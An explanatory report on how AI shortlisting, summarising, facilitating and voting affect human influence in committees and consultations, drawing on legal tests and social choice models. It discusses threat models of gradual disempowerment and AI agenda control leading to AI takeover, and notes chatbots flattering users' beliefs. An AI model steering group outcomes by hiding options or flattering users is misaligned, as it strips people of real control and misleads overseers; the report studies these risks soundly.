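# Human Agency When AI Structures Collective Decisions: Formal and Substantive Participation

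## Collective decisions and where AI enters them

A collective decision is a choice made for a whole group through a procedure its members share, such as a committee vote, a public consultation or a citizens' assembly (a body of ordinary residents who study a policy question and recommend an answer). AI systems now sort public comments, summarise debates, prompt quiet members to speak and advise voters within these procedures, and in a few experiments they vote themselves. People can keep the same seats and votes when AI is introduced, but the influence these give them may change. That may also change the group's collective agency, meaning its capacity to set its own aims, choose among real alternatives and revise its choices.

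### Five stages, and what AI can do at each

Most collective decisions pass through five stages, although a small group may complete nearly all of them in one evening. Someone chooses the question and the options. Someone gathers views and information. The members discuss, and then they vote or decide by some other rule. Someone then carries out the decision, and the group reviews the result and revises the decision if it still can. These stages can be divided more finely. For example, *Agora* (2026) cites McKinney's list of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies alone.

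The choice of options is the stage of a collective decision that outsiders see least. An AI system can cut a hundred proposals to five at this stage, or write the options itself. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a policy brief from a German foundation, describes tools that cluster people's comments before a deliberation begins and so help to set its agenda. Whoever does this work has agenda control, which is power over which options reach the people who decide, and in what order or wording. Image generators can also be used at this stage. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* (2026), a chapter from the intergovernmental organisation's study of AI in public participation, reports that the city of Helsinki used one in 2023 to picture new uses for three central streets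 together with residents and local businesses. In the OECD's account, the summer closure of those streets to cars was already a premise of the exercise.

Governments seem to use AI most for gathering views. Across the 50 cases from 22 countries in the OECD study, Bertelsmann Stiftung counts 15 uses of "sense-making" (software that sorts and summarises large amounts of text), nine of chat assistants and eight of translation. Volume explains much of this. The French national consultation of 2019, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million online submissions, and the organisers used an AI tool to analyse and cluster them. No minister could read that many, so in practice the clusters replace the submissions. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* (2026) also raises the possibility that officials who can simulate citizens will think they no longer need to consult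 real ones.

AI can take several roles in the discussion itself. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) sorts earlier research into four of them: moderation, facilitation, mediation and debating. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots.) A moderator screens out spam and abuse. A facilitator guides a live discussion by prompting, summarising or proposing next steps. In 2021, Alice, the AI facilitator on an online platform at Stanford, shared out speaking time among 514 Chileans during a three-day discussion of pensions and healthcare that the Chilean Senate helped to organise. A mediator drafts statements that aim to win agreement from people who disagree. A debater puts counterarguments to the group. A fifth role, missing from that list, is the adviser, which recommends an answer.

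Some designers try to keep the AI facilitator out of the substance of the discussion. In the experiment in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), the facilitator gave no recommendations, so that the group would still feel that it owned the decision. Its messages were still much longer than those of human facilitators and kept arriving throughout a ten-minute chat, and participants found it more distracting. A system that sticks to process may therefore still take up time in which people would have talked to one another. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) lists the question of who decides whether a discussion needs an intervention among the recurring tensions in this kind of design.

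AI can enter a vote as a member with a vote of its own or as a delegate, a system that speaks or votes for a person or organisation. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* describes a study by Zheng and colleagues in which an agent joined a group task as an equal member, gave its assessments, discussed and voted. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) notes a proposal to use AI delegates as proxies in shareholder voting, and *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses what people would choose to reveal to their delegates. An AI member slightly dilutes everyone else's vote. A delegate adds no vote, but it might not vote as its principal would have.

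The use of AI in execution and review is the least documented. An AI system could make the payments, draft the implementing text, track the results and write the report on whether the policy worked. Bertelsmann Stiftung sees early "agentic" systems that can manage a process from end to end with little human input, though it says their use in public participation is still limited. This stage matters for reversibility, which is people's practical ability to undo a decision or take back a role they gave to an AI system. A literature on "gradual disempowerment" examines how many small, sensible handovers can add up to something people cannot reverse.

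### Formal and substantive participation

A block of flats has a leaking roof, and its owners' association decides on the repair without using AI. The chair gets one quote from one contractor and sends it round the afternoon before the annual meeting. Thirty owners come, ask questions for twenty minutes and approve the plan by 27 votes to 3. Nobody breaks a rule. Each owner has formal participation, which means a recognised place in the procedure, such as a seat, a vote, a right to comment or a duty to sign off. But the owners mostly lack substantive participation, which means a real chance to shape the options, the reasoning or the outcome. Their only alternative to the plan is to leave the roof leaking, so the large majority is poor evidence of what they would have picked from three quotes.

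The plan may have been a good one and the chair honest. Substantive participation does not require winning. An owner who proposes a cheap patch, hears the others argue against it and loses the vote has still had a lot of it. Substantive participation also comes in degrees, which makes it harder to measure than formal participation, since an owner either has a vote or doesn't.

Suppose the chair uses an AI system to rank bids from twelve contractors, and the owners see only the top three. This may well be an improvement, since no volunteer was going to read all twelve. But if the system marked down every firm that offered to patch the roof, the owners will carefully compare three bids for a new roof and never learn that a patch was available.

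Public bodies held the equivalent of the one-quote meeting long before they had AI. The OECD describes "tick-the-box" consultations, which officials run because the law requires them. In its 2023 survey of trust, only slightly more than one in three people thought their government would change a policy in response to majority opinion, and fewer than one in three thought it would adopt the view expressed in a public consultation. Both figures were lower than in 2021. AI can give a ministry a better summary of a consultation, but the ministry can still ignore it. The OECD is clear that AI tools cannot repair the gap between participation and the decisions governments take.

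### Power over what never comes up

Political scientists were debating the problem with the roof meeting in the early 1960s. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961), and scholars of his "pluralist" school had concluded that power was spread widely in the communities they studied. Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that the pluralists saw only one of power's two faces, the one visible in open decisions, where an observer can note who proposed, who opposed and who won. The other face works earlier and keeps matters off the agenda. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz called this "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

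They also pointed out that researchers who look only at decisions, and credit everyone who takes part with some power, have assumed in advance that power is widely spread. Thirty owners took part in the roof vote, and by Bertelsmann Stiftung's account, more than 18,000 people joined an online consultation that the Finnish innovation lab Sitra ran in 2024 on the AI-powered platform Polis. These figures show how many people took part, but not how much influence they had.

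Only part of the theory applies to AI. For Bachrach and Baratz, power in the strict sense exists only where two parties are in conflict and one complies because it fears a sanction from the other. A shortlist involves no such threat. Nondecision-making, as they describe it, also sounds like something people do on purpose to protect an interest, whereas an AI system can drop the same kind of option every time without anyone intending it. Their advice to look at what happens before the vote still applies.

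Critics found even that advice hard to follow. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz's approach does not help empirical analysis and simply encourages concern for the minutiae of political action. The complaint has some force, because a proposal that nobody made leaves no record. AI may make the problem easier when it selects from existing options. If the organisers keep all twelve bids, an auditor can compare them with the three that the owners saw, or run the ranking again under different instructions. When the system writes the options itself, however, there are no rejected bids to examine.

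### Two views of what AI does to participation

On the hollowing-out view, AI can make human choice less meaningful while leaving the procedure intact. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, treats agenda control as one route to that result. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle route, because the AI system casts no vote and people never hear of the options it left out.

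On the wider-participation view, AI lets more people take part, and on better terms. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper for a machine-learning conference, starts from a trade-off: citizens' assemblies deliberate well but typically have 50 to 200 members, while open comment periods take in huge numbers of people who never engage with one another. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland think AI can translate, summarise and prompt reflection cheaply enough to ease the trade-off, with people still drawing the conclusions.

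These views conflict less than one might expect. Enríquez and colleagues want to keep AI at a distance from formal decisions. They approve of systems that find agreement in what people have already said, but are wary of systems that write the consensus statement. Boudreaux says that in some ways his own agency has grown with AI. The main disagreement is over whether AI assistance remains only assistance. Enríquez and colleagues hold that clustering and summarising thousands of comments does not require AI to make judgements for participants. That seems too quick, because something has to settle which comments make the same point and which are too rare to mention, and they concede in the same paper that AI summaries underrepresent minority views. Their workflow for online deliberation also runs only from eliciting input to synthesis, so it omits choosing the question, where much of agenda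 control is exercised, and carrying out the result.

The hollowing-out view can also be faulted when it compares AI-shaped decisions with an ideal that the roof meeting never came near. If the owners would otherwise see only the chair's single quote, they probably gain from an AI shortlist. Sometimes the alternative is no consultation at all. One risk of not using AI, according to the OECD, is that governments will give up on some consultations because they lack the staff to run them.

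### What kinds of evidence bear on the dispute

Moon and Boudreaux's formal model represents a decision as the groups of members who can settle it, which lets them work out how those groups change when AI systems join or people drop out. The results follow from the model's stated assumptions, so they cannot show how common such changes are in real committees.

Experiments are better at establishing cause. Researchers give some groups an AI system and others a human or nothing, then compare what the groups decide. If the system measurably shifts the outcome, that counts as steering, whether or not anyone intended it. The usual limits of experiments are rather severe here, because researchers can learn little from a ten-minute chat about how five years of AI-written briefing papers affect a board.

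Audits compare a system's inputs with its outputs. Enríquez and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that AI summaries systematically underrepresent minority perspectives and vary with the order of the inputs. Such an audit can find a distortion that no participant would notice, but it does not show whether anyone relied on the summary or whether a faithful one would have changed the decision.

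Usage records cover what people do with AI advice in their ordinary work. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation. A low override rate could result from deference, which means accepting a system's advice in place of one's own judgement, but it could also result from excellent advice or from advice that the system had fitted to its audience. An example from Bachrach and Baratz illustrates the last possibility. A president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like may see every one become law, but this doesn't prove that the president has power over Congress. Chatbots have a documented tendency to validate what their users already believe, so a high acceptance rate should be interpreted carefully.

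Documented cases show what institutions do with AI outside the laboratory, and sometimes whether its output was used in a decision. Their weakness is how they are selected. The OECD found its 50 cases through desk research and states that the findings do not generalise to other uses of AI in participation; 32 of the 50 came from pilots or ad hoc initiatives. Such cases often include surveys of participants. These are useful because people who feel unheard may stop taking part, but participants can be satisfied without having influenced the decision, as the owners at the roof meeting might have been.

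## Tests for telling meaningful participation from nominal participation

Planners, judges, treaty bodies, regulators and philosophers have all produced tests of whether participation is more than nominal, mostly for decisions that did not involve AI. They disagree about whether this depends on who holds the power, how much is still undecided when people join in, or what the person who signs off actually does.

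### Who holds the power

The best-known test comes from US city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, defined citizen participation as citizen power and ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have to determine the final plan. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials put people on committees to "educate" or "cure" them. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may hear, speak and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

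Consultation alone is "still a sham" on this test, because people have no assurance that officials will take their views into account. It can also mislead officials who do listen. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods kept finding that mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers had answered without knowing what their options were. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was a possibility. An official who built every playground they asked for might therefore not have provided what they would have chosen with that information.

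The ladder is too crude to capture some of the evidence in the same article, and Arnstein conceded that the real world might have 150 rungs with less sharp distinctions between them. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. The plan changed even though this was only a consultation. Counting seats is no more reliable than the ladder. In Philadelphia, the residents' organisation held just five of eleven seats on the policy committee, but the city's planning agency could not send a plan to the council until the organisation had reviewed it and negotiated any differences. The organisation also had more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners.

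*Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), a position paper by Ovadya and colleagues, applies a similar idea to decisions about AI. Its Democracy Levels framework measures how far an authority, such as an AI company, has handed its power over a given set of decisions to a democratic process. At the lower levels, the process only advises the authority. Higher up, its results are binding, and towards the top the public also controls which questions come up and how the process works. A company that convenes a thousand people and publishes their recommendations but remains free to ignore them would sit near the bottom, however good the discussion was. The upper levels matter most for AI shortlists, because a group can hold a binding vote and still have no control over what it votes on.

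### How much is still open

English judges assess a consultation by when the authority held it and how it treated the answers. They do not require the authority to give up any power. The test goes back to a 1985 case against the London borough of Brent, which had adopted proposals that differed from the ones it consulted on. Stephen Sedley, counsel for the challengers, put forward four requirements, now known as the Gunning principles. *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023), a Court of Appeal judgment, restates them. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and take their responses conscientiously into account.

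The Supreme Court approved these requirements in *R (Moseley) v LB Haringey* (2014), as Monckton Chambers noted. The London borough of Haringey had asked residents about a cut in council tax relief without presenting other ways to cover the shortfall, and the court found the consultation unlawful. According to the Legal Action Group, a legal publisher, failure to meet the requirements usually makes a consultation unlawful and allows a court to quash the decision, even if the authority had no duty to consult.

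Officials are still allowed to have a favourite. In a 2024 case that 11KBW, a barristers' chambers, summarised in *Consultation*, the judge considered whether there was a real possibility of predetermination, as distinct from predisposition. This distinction is hard to apply to an AI shortlist, since a chair can have an open mind about three options after software has removed all the others. The principles also apply only where there are specific proposals, according to Monckton Chambers in *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations* (2023), so they may well not cover a chat assistant that collects residents' general hopes for their town.

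The Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty signed in Denmark in 1998, is stricter about timing. The public must be able to take part early, "when all options are open". *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) summarises how the treaty's compliance committee has interpreted this requirement over two decades of complaints. An authority fails if it has already decided whether to build a landfill or an incinerator and offers people only a choice of two sites. A legal power to refuse an application is not enough if authorities never or hardly ever refuse one in comparable circumstances. Authorities must also present the options as open. A Lithuanian notice about an "overhead power line" failed the test because it described only overhead technology, even though officials could still have chosen to bury the cable.

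The committee is more lenient than the phrase "all options" suggests. Authorities may promote the option they prefer, and they need not show the public every idea they briefly considered. But people must be able to challenge the options and propose others, and the authority must consider those proposals and explain why it rejects any of them. Options rejected at an earlier stage can stay rejected if the public took part in that stage. By analogy, an AI system could cut forty ideas to three without breaching the principle if participants had a say in the cutting or could restore ideas afterwards.

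The committee has also addressed summaries. Schneider and Andrusevych report that, after a complaint about Belarus, it required that the deciding authority receive the full content of all comments. They add that in a Polish case it allowed officials to group comments only if they could show how they had treated each one. Read literally, this rules out giving a minister only an AI summary of a large environmental consultation. "Due account" means that the authority seriously considers every comment, including those it rejects, but it does not give the public a veto.

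### Whether the person who signs off decides anything

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone about a person, with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation could evade it by having someone click "approve" on each decision. By 2019, EU and UK regulators had warned in guidance that human reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

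UK law now takes a more permissive approach to automated decisions. As Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, new provisions replaced Article 22 there on 5 February 2026 and turned a general ban with exceptions into permission with safeguards. They also put the idea of meaningful involvement into the statute. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) The reviewer should:

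- look at the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens long before anyone decides a particular case. The ICO consulted on this draft until 29 May 2026, and a statutory code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

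The closest real parallel to an AI shortlist comes from recruitment. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO found that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, when in practice the tools were making some of them. In its case study, a hiring manager can see every candidate's answers along with a score of red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a human clicked on each one, so the same person's involvement can be meaningful for some candidates and nominal for others.

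The EU's highest court went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this depended on a factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court also said, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that treating the score as only a preparatory step would risk circumventing Article 22.

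The SCHUFA court and the Aarhus committee thus both considered how often anyone used a formal power, not only whether it existed. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because a lender that thought hard about every case might also follow an excellent score nearly every time.

Enforcement is easier when no human took part in the decision. IO+ reported in *Uber fined €825M* (2026) that the Dutch regulator fined Uber about €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts without human involvement. According to Biçer's *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (2026), Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that people are now involved. Whether their involvement is enough depends on what they do.

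These data protection rules protect the person a decision is about, so they cover few collective decisions. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO treats an AI summary of a meeting as out of scope in most cases, because it is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The EU AI Act separately requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a philosophical test, developed with autonomous weapons in mind, that gives more weight to design. The test has two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible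 for its effects. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not help the system meet either condition. A well-designed system might meet both without a human approving each output.

This account leaves open whose reasons count in a collective decision. If a chair understands the software perfectly and it responds faithfully to the chair's reasons, a human is in control, but the other members may have no influence.

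### Six questions

The following questions combine these tests for use on collective decisions. The list is new to this report, and no court, regulator or scholar named above has adopted it.

1. Can participants add or restore options? The Aarhus committee expects this even where the authority has a favourite.
2. Can they see what was left out? The mothers in the playground surveys could not, and nor could the council taxpayers of Haringey.
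3. Have they the time and skill to judge differently? Schneider and Andrusevych describe a Spanish case in which the public had one month to read thousands of pages on two computers. Residents in the US programmes that Arnstein studied often had the seats but no independent technical help.
4. Would different input have changed the outcome? This is the point of the SCHUFA finding about refusals, and of the tracking condition.
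5. Do they get reasons? Under the Gunning principles people need reasons for a proposal before they respond. Under the Aarhus rules they must also be able to learn why the authority decided as it did. The ICO, in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), adds that an organisation should understand why its system did not prefer the alternatives it considered.
6. Can they reopen the matter? UK law lets a person contest a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. The Aarhus rules can require fresh participation when an authority reconsiders a project's operating conditions, and the committee refused to treat even a two-year extension as minimal.

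A "no" to one of these questions does not prove that participation is nominal. A trial jury cannot invent a new verdict, and in England it gives no reasons, but few people would call its role nominal. The question about influence comes closest to what substantive participation means, because a body can give good reasons for its decisions and still ignore everyone who took part. The other questions mostly help to explain why influence is missing or help people discover that it is.

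### Seven members and three options

Suppose a town receives a bequest of £300,000 and appoints seven residents to decide how to spend it. Other residents send in forty proposals. The town clerk asks an AI system for the best three, and it returns a playground, new street lighting and a resurfaced car park. The seven residents get clear summaries of all three, discuss them for an evening and vote. The playground gets four votes, the lighting two and the car park one.

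The system had ranked a community repair workshop ninth because its running costs were uncertain. Five of the seven members would have preferred it to anything on the shortlist, but they never saw it, though nobody had meant to hide it.

Several existing tests would fail to detect the problem. Residents hold every seat and their vote binds the town, so a quick reading of Arnstein's ladder puts them near the top, though a careful reading does not, because Arnstein expected citizens in control to be in charge of policy as well. The data protection rules do not apply to a choice between a playground and a car park. The Aarhus standard comes closest to detecting the problem, but it would bind the town only if the project fell under the convention.

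Judged by the six questions, the members cannot add or restore options if the clerk has told them to pick one of three. If the rules allow a motion from the floor, they could in principle restore the workshop, but someone would have to know it existed. The members also cannot see what was left out, which is the easiest fault to fix because a list of forty titles, with a line on each, fits on two or three pages.

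The result for time and skill is mixed. The members had enough of both to compare three proposals but not forty, which would have taken ten hours at fifteen minutes each. That was a good reason to use the system. But they could have checked the ten or so proposals nearest the cutoff, which included the workshop.

The members have reasons for and against each shortlisted option but none for the exclusions. The clerk could ask the system why the workshop came ninth, but the explanation might not match what drove the ranking. Repeating the ranking without the running-cost criterion would be a better check. The members could probably vote again next week, but they have little reason to ask for a second vote unless they learn of the workshop. They could not reopen the matter once the town has built the playground. The Aarhus committee recognised this problem with industrial plants, where political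 and commercial pressure tends to close off discussion after construction.

So their participation was substantive for the three shortlisted options and close to nominal for the other thirty-seven. This doesn't show that the AI system made things worse, since a busy clerk who read all forty proposals alone might have picked the same three. It also doesn't show that the workshop was the better choice, because an hour's discussion of its running costs might have changed some minds. In a real committee, nobody would know about the five hidden preferences unless someone showed the members the full list and asked.

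### When no single vote matters

An obvious objection to the influence question is that a single voter almost never changes a result. In the committee's vote, one switched vote could at most have forced a tie between the playground and the lighting. In a national election with a margin of thousands, hardly any voter could have changed the result by voting differently. If participation is meaningful only when it changes the outcome, nearly every voter in nearly every fair election participates only nominally.

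The individual version of the question is still a poor test if it is about a person's chance, before the vote, of deciding the outcome. Suppose a committee of seven is choosing between two options, and six of the members vote as if by tossing a coin. The seventh member's vote decides the matter when the others split three to three, which happens in 20 of 64 possible cases, or 31%. With 1,000,001 voters and the same generous assumption, the chance is about 0.08%. Participation would score higher on this test in small bodies and close votes, but neither of those makes it meaningful.

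It is better to ask whether the participants as a group could realistically have given input, under the rules as they understood them, that would have changed the outcome in the direction they wanted. A fair election passes this test because the other candidate wins if enough people vote that way. A consultation fails if the minister has already decided, since even ten thousand hostile comments would have made no difference. The committee passes for the lighting, which any four members could have chosen, but fails for the workshop, because it was not among the three options on the ballot and the town would have got something else even if all seven members had wanted it.

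The words "in the direction they wanted" exclude noise. If an AI summary changes when someone shuffles the order of the comments, different input produces a different result, but not because of anything people said. The words "as they understood them" exclude the defence, nearly always available, that members could have refused to vote and demanded a new list. An option that nobody knows about is weak evidence of influence, for much the same reason that the decision on the Lithuanian power line had to look open as well as be open.

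The group version can be too easy to pass. Two of the seven members might lose every vote for years while the committee as a whole remains in control. That isn't a problem if those two can sometimes persuade the others, but the votes alone are not enough to tell whether they can. It is also reasonable to expect individual influence when people contribute arguments instead of votes. One resident who points out that a site floods may change a plan that a thousand people supported, and an official who only counts comments will miss that argument.

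To check whether input affects the decisions of human officials, an observer can usually only look at what they did in comparable cases. With an AI shortlist, a second run using the members' own criteria would show whether different input changes the shortlist. The clerk would have to put the workshop before the seven members and let them vote again to find out whether different input changes the decision.

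## Formal models of deciding groups and agenda control

The seven residents who chose the playground held every vote, so counting votes would not have revealed a problem. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions, has better tools for such cases. Some research measures how the power to decide shifts when AI systems join a group. Older research, unrelated to AI, examines how much power comes from writing the proposals.

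### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux describe a group by its decisive coalitions, the sets of members who, if they agree, settle the outcome whatever the others do. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition. Any four are also decisive but not minimal, because if one left, the other three would still win.

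In this model, AI can reduce human agency in three ways. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles. Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power themselves, which changes who is in the decisive groups. The third way is AI agenda control, as with the clerk's shortlist.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics to track these changes: the distribution of decisive coalitions (which sets of members can settle an outcome), the size of the minimal coalitions, and their composition, such as how many of their members are human. An observer can work out all three for a simple committee from its rules and membership list, without access to the AI system. This makes the metrics easy to use but limits what they can detect.

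*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses the same theory for the opposite purpose, asking how people could collectively control AI systems. It models a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome. Researchers can then judge the system by the criteria they already apply to voting rules.

### Two AI members on a committee of five

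A committee of five people under majority rule has ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. If two people leave and the committee abolishes their seats, any two of the remaining three can win, so there are three minimal coalitions, each with two members. People still make every decision, but only two of them have to agree instead of three.

Suppose instead that AI systems take the two seats. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three members. Six contain two people and one AI system, three contain one person and both AI systems, and only one is all human, although people hold 60% of the seats. However, no coalition consists of AI systems alone, and the three people win whenever they agree.

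If the two AI systems always vote alike, as they well might when running on the same model with the same instructions, only four minimal winning coalitions remain: the three people together, or the AI pair with any one of them. If each person votes at random, with either choice equally likely, the pair, with two-fifths of the seats, decides the result unless all three people agree, so its vote is decisive 75% of the time. Each person's vote is decisive 25% of the time, a third as often as the pair's and down from 37.5% on a committee of five independent members.

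The choice of which coalitions to track also matters. If AI systems replace the five people one at a time, the number of all-human minimal coalitions falls from ten to four, then to one, then to zero, so most of the loss comes with the first replacement. The number of all-AI coalitions stays at zero until the third replacement, then rises to one, four and ten. An observer who tracked only all-human coalitions would therefore become concerned very early, but one who tracked only all-AI coalitions would see no change until people had lost their majority.

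Both counts depend on who holds the seats, which may be the wrong thing to measure. An AI delegate that votes exactly as its principal would have voted counts as an AI member, although nobody has lost any influence. Two people who always adopt the same chatbot's recommendation count as human, although they behave just like the AI pair. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests also tracking trends such as how much time people have to decide and whether an AI system handles one task or many. These would capture some of what a membership list leaves out.

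### One coalition that decides everything

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Boudreaux describes this state as one in which AI systems are in control and people may be unable to take power back.

A single minimal coalition is not harmful in itself, however. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all its members, and so does a partnership in which every partner has a veto. If two people left the committee of five without being replaced and the rules still required three votes, the remaining three would be the only minimal coalition. A single minimal coalition endangers human agency when it contains few people or none, so judging the danger requires knowing the size and composition of coalitions as well as their number.

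Gafni (2025) offers some theoretical support for the idea that such a state would last. The paper studies groups that use their voting rule to decide whether to replace that rule, and calls a rule "self-maintaining" if no other rule can replace it this way. In one case, where members' preferences are independent, identically distributed and unbiased, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining. A dictatorship is the one-member version of Moon and Boudreaux's end state. But the result applies only within the formal system, and people can act outside it by striking, suing or switching off a server. The result also gives no reason to expect a group to choose a dictator in the first place.

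### Whether the counts register agenda control

If the committee again has five human members but an AI system chooses which proposals they vote on, there are ten minimal coalitions of three humans each, just as there would be without AI. Counted this way, the metrics don't capture agenda control at all, even though it is one of the three mechanisms that Moon and Boudreaux set out to track.

Counting decisive coalitions separately for each option would show it, because the residents' repair workshop would have had none.

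Another approach counts the agenda setter as a member. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) do this in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, for a legislature in which one person makes all the proposals. Nothing can pass unless the setter proposes it, so every coalition that can change anything contains the setter and a majority of the voters. The committee of five then has ten minimal coalitions, each made up of the setter and three voters, so none is all human.

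| Committee under majority rule | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All-human coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, after two seats disappear | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people and two independent AI members | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Three people and two AI members who always vote alike | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Five people and an AI agenda setter, counting voters only | 10 | 3 | 10 |
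| Five people and an AI agenda setter, counting the setter too | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The last row could exaggerate an AI agenda setter's power. The setter cannot pass anything alone, and any three people can vote a proposal down and keep the default, which is the outcome if nothing passes. The table therefore doesn't show whether sole control of proposals is a minor advantage or close to control of the outcome. Ali and colleagues' theorem is about this question.

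### How a setter gets past a majority

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that an agenda setter can often lead a majority to whatever policy the setter likes, because majority preferences can form a cycle. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even though each voter's preferences are consistent. A setter who offers the right options in the right order can then reach a policy that would have lost a direct vote against the starting point.

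Ali and colleagues give an example with three voters and four policies. The setter has no vote.

| | Likes best | Second | Third | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The initial default is z. In each round the setter proposes one policy, the voters choose between it and the current default, and the winner becomes the new default. The policy that wins the last round takes effect.

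The setter first proposes y, which beats z with the votes of voters 2 and 3. The setter then proposes x, which beats y with the votes of voters 1 and 2, and finally w, which beats x with the votes of voters 1 and 3. The group ends up with w, the setter's favourite, even though all three voters prefer z, the option they started with.

### Why looking ahead does not save the voters

The voters in that account compare only the two options in front of them. Experienced voters would think ahead to later votes, and theorists long regarded this foresight as a safeguard against agenda control.

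Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that if the setter has to fix the whole sequence of proposals in advance, it can obtain only policies that the default does not "cover". One policy covers another if it beats the other by majority vote and every policy that beats the first also beats the second. In the example, z covers w because z beats w and so does y, the only policy that beats z. The setter's best remaining result is x, which it gets by listing x first and y second. Most voters prefer z to x, but they can see that rejecting x would leave them with y. This restraint on the setter does not help most of the voters, since voters 1 and 3 both prefer w to x.

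*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* had already questioned how well strategic voting protects against agenda control. Earlier theorists had assumed one type of agenda, which legislatures and committees often do not use. When every type that common parliamentary practice allows is considered, agendas influence outcomes more, even when members vote strategically.

Ali and colleagues let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote, rather than requiring a sequence fixed in advance. The setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals. The voters foresee how later rounds will go, and each votes as if their own vote will decide the outcome. With three rounds, the voters still end up with w.

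We can see this by starting from the last round, when voters only have to compare the proposal with the default. If the default is z, the setter proposes y, since nothing else would beat z. If the default is y, the setter proposes x, and if it is x, the setter proposes w. Each of these proposals passes.

Now suppose the default in the second round is y and the setter proposes x. If the voters reject x, the setter will propose it again in the last round, and it will pass. If they accept x, the setter will then propose w, which will pass. The second-round vote therefore decides whether the final outcome is x or w, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. Voter 3 likes x least and y best, but votes for x over y because that is the only way to avoid x as the final outcome.

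The same thing happens in the first round. If the voters reject y and keep z, they will end up with x after the two remaining rounds. If they accept y, they will end up with w. Voters 1 and 3 again prefer w, so y passes.

If the three voters agreed to keep z and reject everything else, the agreement would fail unless they had some way to bind themselves. If z were still in place in the last round, the setter would offer y, and voters 2 and 3 would accept it. A pact between voters 2 and 3 to accept y and stop there would also need to be binding, because voter 2 would otherwise desert it for x. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voting blocs would weaken the setter.

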